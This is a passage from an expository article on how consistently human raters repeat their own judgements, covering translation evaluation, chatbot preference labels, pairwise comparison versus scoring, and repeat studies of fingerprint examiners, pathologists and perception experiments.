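| Agreement on ranking (Kendall) | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Marked an error in the same passage again | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Marked a major error in the same passage again | 82.6% | 82.1% |

In Kocmi and colleagues' own figures, MQM raters repeated their rankings better than ESA raters did, although the paper says ESA was more consistent on every measure. Under the assumptions of classical test theory, the Pearson correlations imply that raters' scores can correlate with the right scores at most 0.63 for ESA and 0.43 for MQM. The MQM limit is low partly because raters marked only about one error for every two passages. When most scores are at or near zero, a few passages with several errors can largely determine the correlation.

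The percentages in the table can't be converted to values of d because they leave out passages in which the rater marked nothing either time. The rater gave the same answer twice for those passages too, so including them would lower the rate of change.

Agreement was much poorer on where exactly the errors were. MQM raters marked an overlapping stretch of text in both rounds in only 29.3% of cases. They gave it the same severity in 16.9% and the same category in 18.9%, and matched on both in 11.6%. When the subcategory also had to match, the figure fell to 8.4%. (The text of the paper gives 8.4% for severity and category alone, and the caption attributes the results to ESA, whose raters don't assign categories.)

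Taken at face value, a 70.7% rate of change would mean that at least 35% of the judgements on the marked stretches were wrong. That figure is too high to be a safe minimum, because raters can mark the same error in different places. For example, the German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb for typing in data, and the mistake affects two separate words, the auxiliary "habe" and the participle "eingegeben". A rater who marked one word in June and the other in August would have found the same error twice, but the two marks would not overlap.

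But raters also overlook errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. MQM raters marked 76% of these planted errors and ESA raters 56%, though most ESA raters who missed them still gave the damaged passage a lower score. Since the MQM specialists missed about a quarter of these errors, they probably miss subtler ones more often. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study, by contrast, kept most of their own earlier marks when they saw them again. Finding an error again from scratch is evidently much harder than approving an existing mark.

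Comparing this self-agreement with agreement between raters would be misleading. The MQM raters' marks overlapped with their own second-round marks in 29.3% of cases and with a separate group's marks in 50.2%. But that group had marked more than six times as many errors per passage, so its marks were far more likely to cover any given stretch of text.

### Inconsistency without error

The lowest self-agreement comes from a task with no right answers. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return", repeating the task three times for each myth at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. Shvets had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity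 with them can't be the reason.

This doesn't establish a minimum error rate, because no external fact determines whether a passage is "contact" or "exchange". The changes also weren't random. In *Inanna's Descent*, the start of the same function fell at the same place in two rounds 8 times, little more than the 6.3 expected by chance. But it fell one step apart 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Shvets read much the same sequence of events each time but put the turning points in different places.

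Even if the myths had a correct reading, d would exaggerate such a shift. A step could span one to thirty lines, so a line-by-line comparison could count one moved turning point as thirty contradictions. The same can happen whenever raters label stretches of text, so such studies need to report how far boundaries moved as well as how many labels changed.

### The implied minimums

The table gives a minimum error rate for each set of repeated ratings that supports one, including those from two studies discussed earlier for the effect of waiting time. Every figure depends on the assumption that the items have fixed right answers. The rates can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because the researchers chose their items differently and waited for different lengths of time between ratings. The column for independent repeats uses the formula that works for any number of options.

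| Study | Judgement | Interval | d | Minimum error rate | With independent repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred chatbot answer | 3 days | 32.0% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| *Consistency is Key* | Labels for disputed texts | 2 weeks | 25.8% | 12.9% | 13.9% |
| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | Hateful or not, half of repeats translated | 2–8 weeks | 25.5% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
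| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Overall similarity, 1 to 5 | Same session | 33.3% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Positive or negative words, −4 to 4 | Minutes to days | 37% | 18.5% | 20.6% |

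## Pairwise choices compared with graded scores

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people choosing between chatbot answers changed 32% of their choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people scoring similarity from 1 to 5 changed 33% of their scores. The two rates aren't comparable as measures of reliability. A five-point scale offers more ways to change an answer than a choice between two responses does, and many of those changes are small. How often people reverse a choice also depends on how close the two responses are. We can see how much this matters by calculating how often an imaginary rater, whose judgement is equally noisy in both formats, would change their answers.

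### One rater in both formats

Suppose every response has a quality between 0 and 100. Each time the rater reads a response, their impression of it is its quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Asked for a score, the rater reports the impression. Asked to choose, they form an impression of both responses and pick the higher one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this account of comparisons in 1927. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the general formula, which for equal noise σ on both responses becomes

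P(picking the better response) = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and the √2 appears because both impressions vary. If the responses are 10 points apart, the rater picks the better one 76% of the time. If they judge the same pair twice, independently, they change their choice about 36% of the time (2 × 0.76 × 0.24).

For scores, suppose the rater sorts each impression into five equal bands, giving a 1 to anything below 20 and a 5 to anything 80 or above.

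| Question | Answers that change on a repeat |
|---|---|
| Which is better? (equal quality) | 50% |
| Which is better? (10 points apart) | 36% |
| Which is better? (20 points apart) | 14% |
| Which is better? (30 points apart) | 3% |
| Score from 1 to 5 (quality 50, mid-band) | 48% |
| Score from 1 to 5 (quality 60, on a boundary) | 54% |
| Score from 1 to 5 (quality 10, bottom band) | 27% |

The rater is equally noisy in every row. Away from the ends of the five-point scale, a score changes about half the time. A score in the bottom band changes less often because it can only go up.

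Allowing ties makes a rater's choice more likely to change on a repeat. Suppose the rater calls two responses equal whenever the rater's impressions of them differ by 5 points or less. For responses 10 points apart, d then rises from 36% to 52%, because choices can now also change to or from a tie. Reversals, where the rater switches from preferring one response to preferring the other, fall to 18%.

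If response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, this rater would change 42% of five-point scores, 14% of choices between randomly paired responses, and 11% of pass-or-fail verdicts with a pass mark of 50. The difference between the first two figures comes entirely from the questions asked, but a team that saw them might conclude that its raters were three times as consistent at choosing as at scoring.

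Real noise is less regular than the model assumes. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) uses a version of the model in which one normal distribution covers both differences between people and changes within a person, with the same spread for every item. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) fits ratings and comparisons of images together, and finds that average ratings are roughly linearly related to the quality values inferred from comparisons. But it estimates separate parameters for each dataset, partly because people's inconsistency differs between formats. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether people really are less noisy when they compare, and those experiments must first remove the effects in the table.

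### How much the number of options matters

Adding even one option to a rating scale can make raters much less consistent. In *Classification of speech nasality of individuals with cleft lip and palate*, students who rated how nasal speakers sounded repeated their rating 72.0% of the time on a three-point scale and 53.8% of the time on a four-point scale. Guessing evenly among the options would produce matches 33% and 25% of the time, a difference of about 8 points, so chance alone can't explain the 18-point drop.

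*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared scores with rankings on a much larger scale. More than 100 people judged the entries in a competition between translation systems, using three formats. In the first, they scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency (from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English") and for adequacy (how much of the meaning survived). In the second, they ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. In the third, they ranked only the translations of a short phrase within the sentence. Each judge saw 10% of the items twice.

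For the rankings, the researchers checked whether the judge ranked every pair of translations the same way again, including ties. They also converted the fluency and adequacy scores into rankings, so that a 4 for the first translation and a 3 for the second became "first one better".

| Judgement | Same judge again | Kappa | Different judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 63.0% | 0.537 | 40.0% | 0.250 |
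| Adequacy score | 57.4% | 0.468 | 38.0% | 0.226 |
| Fluency, converted to ranking | 69.0% | 0.535 | 52.0% | 0.281 |
| Adequacy, converted to ranking | 69.6% | 0.544 | 53.8% | 0.307 |
| Sentence ranking | 74.9% | 0.623 | 58.2% | 0.373 |
| Phrase ranking, identical phrases excluded | 82.5% | 0.738 | 69.3% | 0.540 |

Judges repeated their rankings of sentences 11.9 percentage points more often than their fluency scores. Converting the scores to pairwise rankings narrows that gap by 6.0 points, about half. For adequacy, it narrows the gap by 12.2 of 17.5 points, or 70%. Most of this reduction comes from having three possible answers (better, worse or tied) instead of five. Some comes from judges becoming more or less severe between sessions. A judge who gave two translations 4 and 3, and later 5 and 4, changed both scores but kept the order.

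That leaves rankings ahead by five or six points. Comparing could have a real advantage, and the test may understate it, because judges saw rival translations on the screen even when they were scoring. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspect that many used the scales to rank the translations, which someone scoring each translation alone cannot do. Ranking was also quicker, taking 20 seconds per sentence compared with 26 for the two scores.

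If each pair of translations has a right order, at least 12.6% of the sentence rankings were wrong. The minimums are higher for the graded scores, at 18.5% for fluency and 21.3% for adequacy. But only exact matches counted as agreement, so many of the wrong scores may have been off by one point.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, measured how much workers' scores changed when they judged the same translation twice. Crowdworkers rated fluency, some on a five-point scale and some by marking a position on a 100-point line. Each batch of 100 sentences contained ten exact repeats, 40 to 60 judgements after the original, and workers couldn't go back to earlier judgements. On the 100-point line, a worker's repeated scores differed by 14.0 points on average, while two workers' scores for the same sentence differed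 by 28.9. If each sentence has one right score, the mean absolute error was at least half the average difference, which is 7.0 points for the same worker and 14.5 for two workers.

The spread of those differences also gives a rough breakdown of the noise. Half the mean squared difference is about 267 for the same worker and 694 for different workers, so occasion noise made up about 39% of the total. Stable differences between workers, in severity or taste, made up the rest. For Sunkavalli's AI models, occasion noise was about a fifth of the total.

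Graham and colleagues then sorted the 100-point scores into categories and counted how often the same worker's two scores fell into the same one.

| Categories | Same category again | Kappa | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 59.7% | 0.496 | 20.2% |
| Four | 64.6% | 0.528 | 17.7% |
| Two | 85.2% | 0.704 | 7.4% |

All three rows use the same scores. The minimum error rate falls by almost two-thirds because it counts only mistakes large enough to cross a boundary, and two categories have only one boundary. Kappa has the same problem, rising from "moderate" to "substantial" on a widely used scale. The average change of 14.0 points doesn't depend on the categories, so it is the better figure to report. Workers who used a real five-point scale repeated 60.4% of their answers, almost the same as the 59.7% for regrouped scores, so the 100-point line made little difference to consistency.

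The team also tested whether each worker's scores for repeats of a sentence were reliably closer together than their scores for a sentence and a deliberately damaged copy of it. Only 13.1% of workers passed. Their scores for repeated sentences differed by 9.5 points on average, but the test had selected them partly for small differences on those same repeats, so the selection itself accounts for some of the improvement.

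### Whether people compare more reliably than they score

If people compare two items by privately scoring each one and picking the higher score, their direct comparisons should be wrong as often as comparisons derived from other people's scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using questions with known answers. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 crowdworkers either to estimate a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number.

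| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors after converting estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% |

Shah and colleagues found that direct comparison produced fewer errors than scoring in all five tasks. They measured errors against an answer key, which rules out the possibility that comparing only made people more consistently wrong. They infer that people don't compare items by scoring each one first.

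The advantage may be smaller for judgements of quality. Two of the team's tasks had no right answers, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed. The disagreement rate for advertising taglines was 29% with comparisons and 31% with converted scores. For the relevance of image search results, it was 22% and 27%. Rating a chatbot's answer is more like rating a tagline than estimating the distance between two cities.

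In a more recent experiment, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people use both formats. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting scored paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition, then compared the same paintings in pairs two days later. Five specialists judged each category of painting. All five gave a painting the same score only 5.7% of the time, but they gave the same answer to 42.4% of the comparisons. When the researchers converted the scores into choices on the same pairs, unanimity rose to 28.7%. As in the translation study, conversion closed more than half of the gap (23.0 of 36.7 points), but direct comparison still produced more unanimity.

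The specialists always scored the paintings first, so they had already studied each one before comparing them. They also got plenty of practice at comparing. There were far more pairs than paintings, which is the main reason they spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found that eight people judging image captions agreed more with each other, and with the known answers, when they compared directly than when the researchers converted their ratings into comparisons.

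These studies mostly compare different people, whereas a test of self-consistency needs the same people to repeat both formats. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, six observers did this with medical scans. The intraclass correlation between their two rounds averaged 0.53 for pairwise comparisons and 0.32 for scores. Four observers were more consistent when comparing, one was about equally consistent, and one was less consistent, with 0.08 for comparisons and 0.34 for scores. This is weak evidence that comparisons are more consistent on average, because there were so few observers and the intervals around each figure were wide. Most scans also received a 3 or a 4, and such bunching lowers the correlation for scores. A scan's rank combines several comparisons, which averages out some of the noise.

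Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured rater consistency without repeating any ratings. Two translations of one sentence often share a mistake, and a consistent rater should mark it in both. Professional translators marked shared errors the same way in 26.8% of cases when they saw one Chinese-to-English translation at a time, and in 67.5% when they saw the two side by side. For English to German, the rate rose from 45.1% to 78.7%. Some of this increase comes from raters copying a mark from one translation to the other, but consistency also improved by about 20 points between translations that the raters hadn't seen together.

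The translators agreed most when they marked errors in two translations side by side, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.359 for English to German and 0.251 for Chinese to English. Alpha was 0.240 and 0.238 when they only chose the better translation, and 0.235 and 0.218 when they marked errors in one translation at a time. The benefit of comparison may therefore come largely from seeing the alternative while judging, and a team that needs scores could get some of that benefit by showing raters two responses at once.

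### Choices that go round in a circle

Amidei's transitivity check can be applied to pairwise choices but not to single scores. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has chosen in a cycle. If the three responses have a right order, the cycle contains one or two mistakes. At least one choice must be wrong because no order fits all three, and they can't all be wrong because reversing them gives another cycle.

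If a rater judges every pair in a set, each pair belongs to the same number of triples, so the error rate is at least one third of the share of triples that form cycles. There can be more cycles than mistakes, because one wrong choice between two responses can create a cycle with each response that ranks between them.

Most combinations of mistakes produce no cycle. When a rater compares three items in pairs, without ties, the three choices can come out in eight ways. One is entirely correct, two are cycles, and the other five contain at least one mistake but still form a consistent order. For example, if the correct order is A, B, C and the rater's only mistake is to prefer B to A, the choices give the order B, A, C.

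When the noisy rater compares three responses of quality 40, 50 and 60 in pairs, 18.6% of the choices are wrong. Repeating each choice gives an average d of 29%, and so a minimum error rate of 14.6%. Only 9.8% of triples form cycles, so counting cycles gives a minimum of just 3.3%.

Zhao and colleagues used both checks on their specialists. Depending on the specialist, repeated comparisons matched in 78.3% to 93.3% of cases, and 0.10% to 4.47% of triples broke transitivity. If each pair has a right answer, the repeats imply minimum error rates of 3.3% to 10.8%, while the triples imply a minimum of at most about 1.5% for any specialist. A very low rate of intransitive triples is therefore weak evidence that raters seldom make mistakes.

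The transitivity check catches random answers more often when raters can declare ties. Amidei counts 27 possible patterns of answers for three responses, of which 13 are transitive, so someone answering at random would pass 48% of the time, compared with 75% when ties aren't allowed. But when ties are allowed, some intransitive patterns may not be mistakes. A rater who can't tell A from B or B from C may still notice that A is better than C, because two differences too small to see can add up to one large enough to see.

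Vague instructions can also produce cycles even when the rater makes no mistake. In Amidei's example, a rater prefers one sentence to a second and the second to a third on grammar, then prefers the third to the first because it reads more fluently. Each choice is defensible by the criterion the rater used. Amidei therefore considers the check less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, the criterion used in most preference datasets.

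Amidei also suggests saving time by skipping questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the software would record A over C without asking. This guarantees transitive data, but it removes any chance of catching a mistake. If the rater was wrong about A and B, the software may add further wrong answers.

Another approach is to build a ranking from all of a rater's choices and count how many fit it. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), 83% to 89% of each evaluator's choices fitted their own ranking. The other 11% to 17% don't establish an error rate, because a different ranking might fit more of the choices. Each evaluator made only 170 comparisons between 130 texts, so a typical text appeared in two or three. A ranking built from so few choices will fit most of them even if the evaluator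 was careless.

### When scores and choices conflict

A rater might give response A a 5 and response B a 4, then choose B when the two appear together. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for such conflicts in 500 pairs of chatbot responses by converting scores on a 1-to-7 scale into choices and comparing these with direct choices. The two matched in only 40.6% of pairs.

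Most of the mismatches are mild. One format produced a tie and the other a winner in 45.0% of pairs, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Tied scores don't necessarily contradict a choice, because two responses can both deserve a 5 while one is slightly better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. If we count only opposite winners as contradictions, and each pair has a right order, at least 7.1% of Bansal and colleagues' labels were wrong.

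The mismatch also doesn't show that raters contradicted themselves. Thirteen people gave the scores and another thirteen made the choices, so it includes ordinary disagreement between people. As a rough comparison, when the researchers checked one person's choices against the majority of three others in the same format, agreement was 62.7%, with half a point given whenever only one side said "equal". If we score the comparison between formats the same way, agreement is 63.1%, so two groups using different formats agreed about as well as people using the same one. Both sets of labels in the comparison between formats combine several people's answers, which should make them steadier than one person's. The format may therefore still have had some effect, but 60% greatly exaggerates it.

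The team also asked people to score both responses side by side and compared these scores with the ones given to each response alone. The two sets of scores conflicted in 58% of pairs. Much of the conflict can therefore arise without anyone switching from scoring to choosing.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used the same 33 annotators for both formats, which avoided comparing different groups of people. The annotators scored chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" allowed. Two annotators judged each of the 720 pairs.

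| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One person's scores and choices | 60% | 12% |
| Two people's scores | 54% | 14% |
| Two people's choices | 59% | 19% |

If the pairs have a right order, the 12% of opposite winners means that at least 6% of these answers were wrong. Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that scoring and choosing may measure different things, since the same people gave different answers about the same responses. But people also change their answers when the format stays the same. Participants in the memory study changed 32% of their choices this way, which isn't far below the 40% mismatch here. To attribute the mismatch to the format, researchers would also have to repeat each format and show that people contradict themselves more often between formats than within them, which neither study did.

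The table is also evidence against a general advantage for choices. Two people gave the same answer slightly more often when choosing than when scoring, but they also picked opposite winners more often. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that preference data was higher quality.

### Severity, position and size

The clearest benefit of pairwise choice is that a rater's severity cancels out. Someone who marks everything 15 points lower on Thursday changes most of their scores but none of their choices. If we add day-to-day variation in severity to the model, with a standard deviation of 10 points, mid-scale scores change about 63% of the time instead of 51%, while choices between responses 10 points apart still change 36% of the time.

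Training doesn't remove these differences in severity. Zhao and colleagues gave their specialists reference paintings for each point on the scale, which they could consult throughout the scoring. The specialists' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one gave 81% of paintings either a 1 or a 5, while another did so for only 10%. Researchers can correct for such habits by standardizing each rater's scores, but this requires enough scores from each person and doesn't separate a severe rater from one who happened to receive bad items.

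The position of a response can affect pairwise choices, but not the score of a response rated alone. The effect seems modest for people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, partly perhaps because stronger models had written more of the second responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), human judges of chatbot answers in several languages were over 90% consistent when the researchers repeated pairs with the order flipped, which makes a large effect unlikely.

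The greater drawback of pairwise choices is that they don't record how good the responses are. A choice of A over B looks the same whether both are excellent or both are useless. In PARIKSHA, when human annotators had marked both responses as containing made-up information, judges still picked a winner 53% of the time. A developer who saw only those choices would not know that the winning responses were also unusable.

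Choices also don't show how large the mistakes are. When two responses are 10 points apart, the noisy rater chooses wrongly 24% of the time and loses 10 points with each mistake, an average of 2.4 points per choice. When they are 1 point apart, the rater is wrong almost half the time but loses only about half a point on average. The average loss never exceeds 2.4 points at any gap. The share of wrong choices between close pairs can therefore look alarming even though very little quality is at stake. Asking raters how much better the chosen response is, as the memory study did, recovers some of this information but requires them to use a scale again.

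## Mistakes that repeat

Two raters each check 100 chatbot answers for factual errors on Monday and the same 100 again on Thursday. Rater A understands the task but slips at random, with a 20% chance of marking any answer wrongly. Rater B never slips but wrongly believes that the guidelines don't count an out-of-date figure as an error. In 20 of the answers, an out-of-date figure is the only error, so B wrongly passes those 20 both times.

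| | Rater A (on average) | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 64 | 80 |
| Changed answer | 32 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong judgements out of 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Minimum error rate from repeats | 16% | 0% |

Both raters are wrong 20% of the time, but a team that judged them by consistency would keep B and drop A. B's errors are *stable mistakes*, wrong answers that a rater repeats whenever they see the item again.

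The two raters also need different remedies. If A judged every answer three times and the team took the majority verdict, that verdict would be wrong on about 10% of answers, or about 6% with five judgements. B's majority verdict would still be wrong on 20% however many times B judged each answer, so B needs someone to explain the rule.

### How much of the error repeats reveal

With two possible answers, the error rate e is d/2 + s, where s is the share of items that the rater gets wrong both times. The share of the error that the repeats reveal is therefore

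(d/2) / e = 1 − s/e

If the rater has the same error rate in both sessions, r = s/e is the chance that a mistake made in one session also occurs in the other. Half of d therefore equals the rate of errors that the rater doesn't repeat. This is 80% of the error rate for rater A, whose r is 20%, and zero for rater B, whose r is 100%.

If we knew r, we could work backwards from d to the error rate:

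e = d / (2(1 − r))

A d of 32% means an error rate of 20% if raters repeat a fifth of their mistakes, 32% if they repeat half, and 80% if they repeat four-fifths. We can't tell which from the repeat ratings alone, but researchers in several fields have retested people on items with known answers, or at least with expert opinions for comparison.

### Fingerprint examiners

Forensic examiners compare a latent print, such as a smudged mark at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person. They decide that the two came from the same finger or from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. They can also reject the latent print as unusable before comparing it.

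In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner judged 25 pairs of prints from that test again, without being told that the pairs were repeats. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They had made the others difficult by searching an FBI database of about 580 million fingers for close lookalikes.

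The researchers chose most of the pairs at random but deliberately included many that the examiner had got wrong. The table shows what happened to each kind of first decision, except for a few false matches. "No conclusion" includes unusable prints.

| Truth | First decision | Second: same finger | Second: no conclusion | Second: different fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different fingers | Different fingers | 0 | 44 | 426 |
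| Different fingers | No conclusion | 0 | 128 | 47 |
| Same finger | Same finger | 236 | 20 | 9 |
| Same finger | No conclusion | 33 | 479 | 15 |
| Same finger | Different fingers | 47 | 111 | 68 |

Examiners repeated about 90% of their correct decisions, whether they had said "same finger" (89.1%) or "different fingers" (90.6%). The bottom row shows the 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a match. In 68 of them (30.1%), the examiner made the same mistake again.

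Examiners repeated their own false exclusions far more often than chance would produce. When they hadn't wrongly ruled out a match the first time, they did so the second time in only 24 of 792 cases, or 3.0%. A false exclusion was ten times as likely on a pair that the same examiner had already got wrong.

False matches are the more dangerous mistake, since they can implicate an innocent person. Examiners made six in the first test and repeated none of the four that were retested, changing two to "different fingers" and two to inconclusive. One of the four came from an examiner in a separate group of 42. This is weak evidence that false matches don't recur, because even if examiners had a 50% chance of repeating each one, they would repeat none of the four one time in 16.

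Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner, unaware of the first decision, would have repeated 19% of the false exclusions, compared with 30% for the same examiner. If examiners rechecked all their own exclusions months later, wrong exclusions would remain in about 2.7% of same-finger comparisons, compared with 1.7% if a colleague rechecked them. Much of the difference arises because some examiners make far more false exclusions than others, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the person who made the mistake.

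Even so, a colleague's 19% chance of repeating a false exclusion is well above the 5.5% chance of a false exclusion on pairs that the first examiner had not wrongly excluded. Some pairs evidently mislead many people, and a second opinion is less useful for those.

Examiners repeated 92% of their "same finger" decisions on comparisons they had rated easy or moderate and 69% on those they had rated difficult. But their difficulty ratings did not predict which false exclusions they would repeat.

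### What inconclusive answers do to the calculation

Examiners changed their decision on 91 of the 645 different-finger pairs in the table, so d was 14.1% and half of d was 7.1%. But they made no false matches on these pairs in either session, so every change was between the correct answer, "different fingers", and no conclusion.

The 7.1% is a valid minimum only if declining to answer can be a mistake, which requires a right answer to whether the prints contain enough information to decide. Ulery and colleagues write that no absolute criterion exists for this, so they use "error" only for conclusions that contradict the truth. They attribute much of the inconsistency to borderline cases that examiners had to force into a category.

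False exclusions, where examiners wrongly rule out a match between prints from the same finger, were overrepresented in the retest. We therefore reduce their weight to 6.3% of same-finger pairs, their share in the first test. After this adjustment, the false exclusion rate averaged over the two sessions is about 5.5%.

When prints are known to match, the answers can be grouped into "different fingers" and anything else. Examiners switched between these groups on about 7.2% of pairs. They wrongly excluded each of those pairs on only one of the two attempts, so these pairs add half of 7.2%, or 3.6%, to the false exclusion rate. Examiners wrongly excluded another 1.9% both times, which brings the rate to the 5.5%. Repeats would then reveal about two-thirds of the false exclusions.

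Someone who doesn't know whether the prints came from the same finger can't do this, because "different fingers" might be the right answer. They can count only contradictions, in which the examiner said "same finger" once and "different fingers" once. These occurred on about 2.4% of the same-finger pairs, and one of the two answers must be wrong, so the error rate is at least 1.2%. That is only about a fifth of the true rate, because most examiners who dropped a false exclusion switched to no conclusion rather than to a match.

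The same problem arises when people check chatbot answers and can respond "can't tell". A rater who switches from "accurate" to "can't tell" may have noticed a mistake, or may only have been less confident that day. Researchers should therefore report direct contradictions separately from changes to or from "can't tell".

### A second fingerprint study

*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested 109 examiners and found the reverse pattern. When some of them judged the same latent prints again, they repeated 94.6% of their correct matches, 31.2% of their false matches and 6.9% of their false exclusions.

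The low figure for false exclusions probably reflects an easier second task. Examiners first compared each latent print with the finger and palm prints of three people, but in the repeat they compared it with only one person's. An examiner who had overlooked the matching finger therefore had far fewer prints to search the second time. The easier task would also explain why examiners repeated only 49.4% of their inconclusive decisions when they received the correct person's prints.

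The figure for false matches is uncertain for a different reason. Examiners made only 42 in the first part of the study, and Pacheco and colleagues suspect that many were clerical errors. The two studies do not give a single value of r that applies to fingerprint examiners, let alone to people who judge chatbot answers. A team that wants to correct d for repeated mistakes has to measure r on its own task and present the items the same way both times.

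### Pathologists reading the same slides

Repeated mistakes seem to be much more common in the diagnosis of moles and melanomas. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, asked 187 pathologists to diagnose skin biopsies. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to the more advanced melanomas. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists examined the same glass slides again without knowing it.

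The second diagnosis fell in the same class as the first in 66.9% of 5,112 cases. If each biopsy has one right class, at least 16.6% of the diagnoses were wrong. The formula for independent repeats with any number of options raises this minimum to 18.2%. But only 52.1% of the first-round diagnoses matched the consensus of three experienced specialists. If the specialists were right, 47.9% of the first-round diagnoses were wrong, almost three times the 16.6% minimum.

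With five classes, some of the missing error, but not all of it, comes from pathologists who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Even if every changed diagnosis went from wrong to wrong, pathologists would still have given the same wrong diagnosis twice in about 15% of cases (47.9% minus 33.1%). This assumes that the 118 pathologists were about as accurate as the whole group and didn't improve between rounds.

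Of the 4,301 diagnoses that differed from the consensus, 87% were in a less serious class. Pathologists chose the mildest class in 31% of their readings of biopsies that the specialists had put in the middle class, which includes the earliest melanomas. Pathologists who chose the mildest class for a biopsy chose it again 77% of the time, so a later reading would often repeat an underestimate.

The specialists could be wrong, because no biological test can settle the diagnosis. They may have a lower threshold for a serious diagnosis than other pathologists do. Elmore and colleagues therefore also compared each diagnosis with the most common one among all the participants. Even by that standard, which treats the participants' shared habits as correct, more than 40% of the diagnoses in the three middle classes were wrong.

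These error rates don't apply to ordinary practice, where most biopsies are of harmless moles and the researchers estimate that the specialists would confirm about 83% of diagnoses. The comparison between repeats and consensus is still a warning for anyone who judges difficult material, because self-disagreement revealed only a third of the pathologists' apparent error. The pathologists contradicted themselves about as often as the people choosing between chatbot answers in the memory study.

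### Double-pass experiments

Perception researchers routinely measure accuracy and self-agreement together. In a double-pass experiment, an observer might decide whether each patch of random speckle contains a faint shape, then judge the same patches again in a different order. The researchers made the patches, so they know the right answers.

If the observer is right 75% of the time and gives the same answer both times on 75% of the repeated patches, then e and d are both 25% and s is 12.5%, so the observer repeats half of their mistakes. If every patch were equally difficult and the repeats were independent, the observer would be wrong twice on only 6.25% of patches (0.25²). The other 6.25 percentage points come from particular patches, such as those in which the speckle happens to look like the shape.

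A model of how the observer decides, which the argument has not needed so far, makes it possible to compare the sources of error. Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, explain the version that Burgess and Colborne introduced in 1988. Each patch produces some evidence for the shape, and the observer answers yes if the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence includes external noise from the speckle, which is identical when the patch returns, and internal noise from the observer, which is different every time.

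External noise causes mistakes that tend to repeat, and internal noise makes the observer change answers. The model has two unknowns: how strongly the shape affects the evidence, and the ratio of internal to external noise. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* notes that accuracy and self-agreement are enough to estimate both, provided the observer doesn't favour one answer.

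"Internal noise" here can include randomness in how observers choose an answer, as well as in what they perceive. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* applies the double-pass method to a simulated observer who chooses each answer with a probability equal to how likely it seems, rather than always picking the likelier one. Such an observer would sometimes change answers even if they perceived each patch identically both times. Double-pass data therefore measure how much of the error is inconsistent, but don't identify the cause.

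Diependaele and colleagues used the method on a large Dutch experiment in which 39 people decided whether strings of letters were real words. The 50th block repeated the 500 strings from the first block. Most people reached it several weeks and more than 20,000 decisions later.

| Strings | Wrong (e) | Changed (d) | Minimum from repeats (d/2) | Wrong both times (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 16% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
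| Non-words | 6% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

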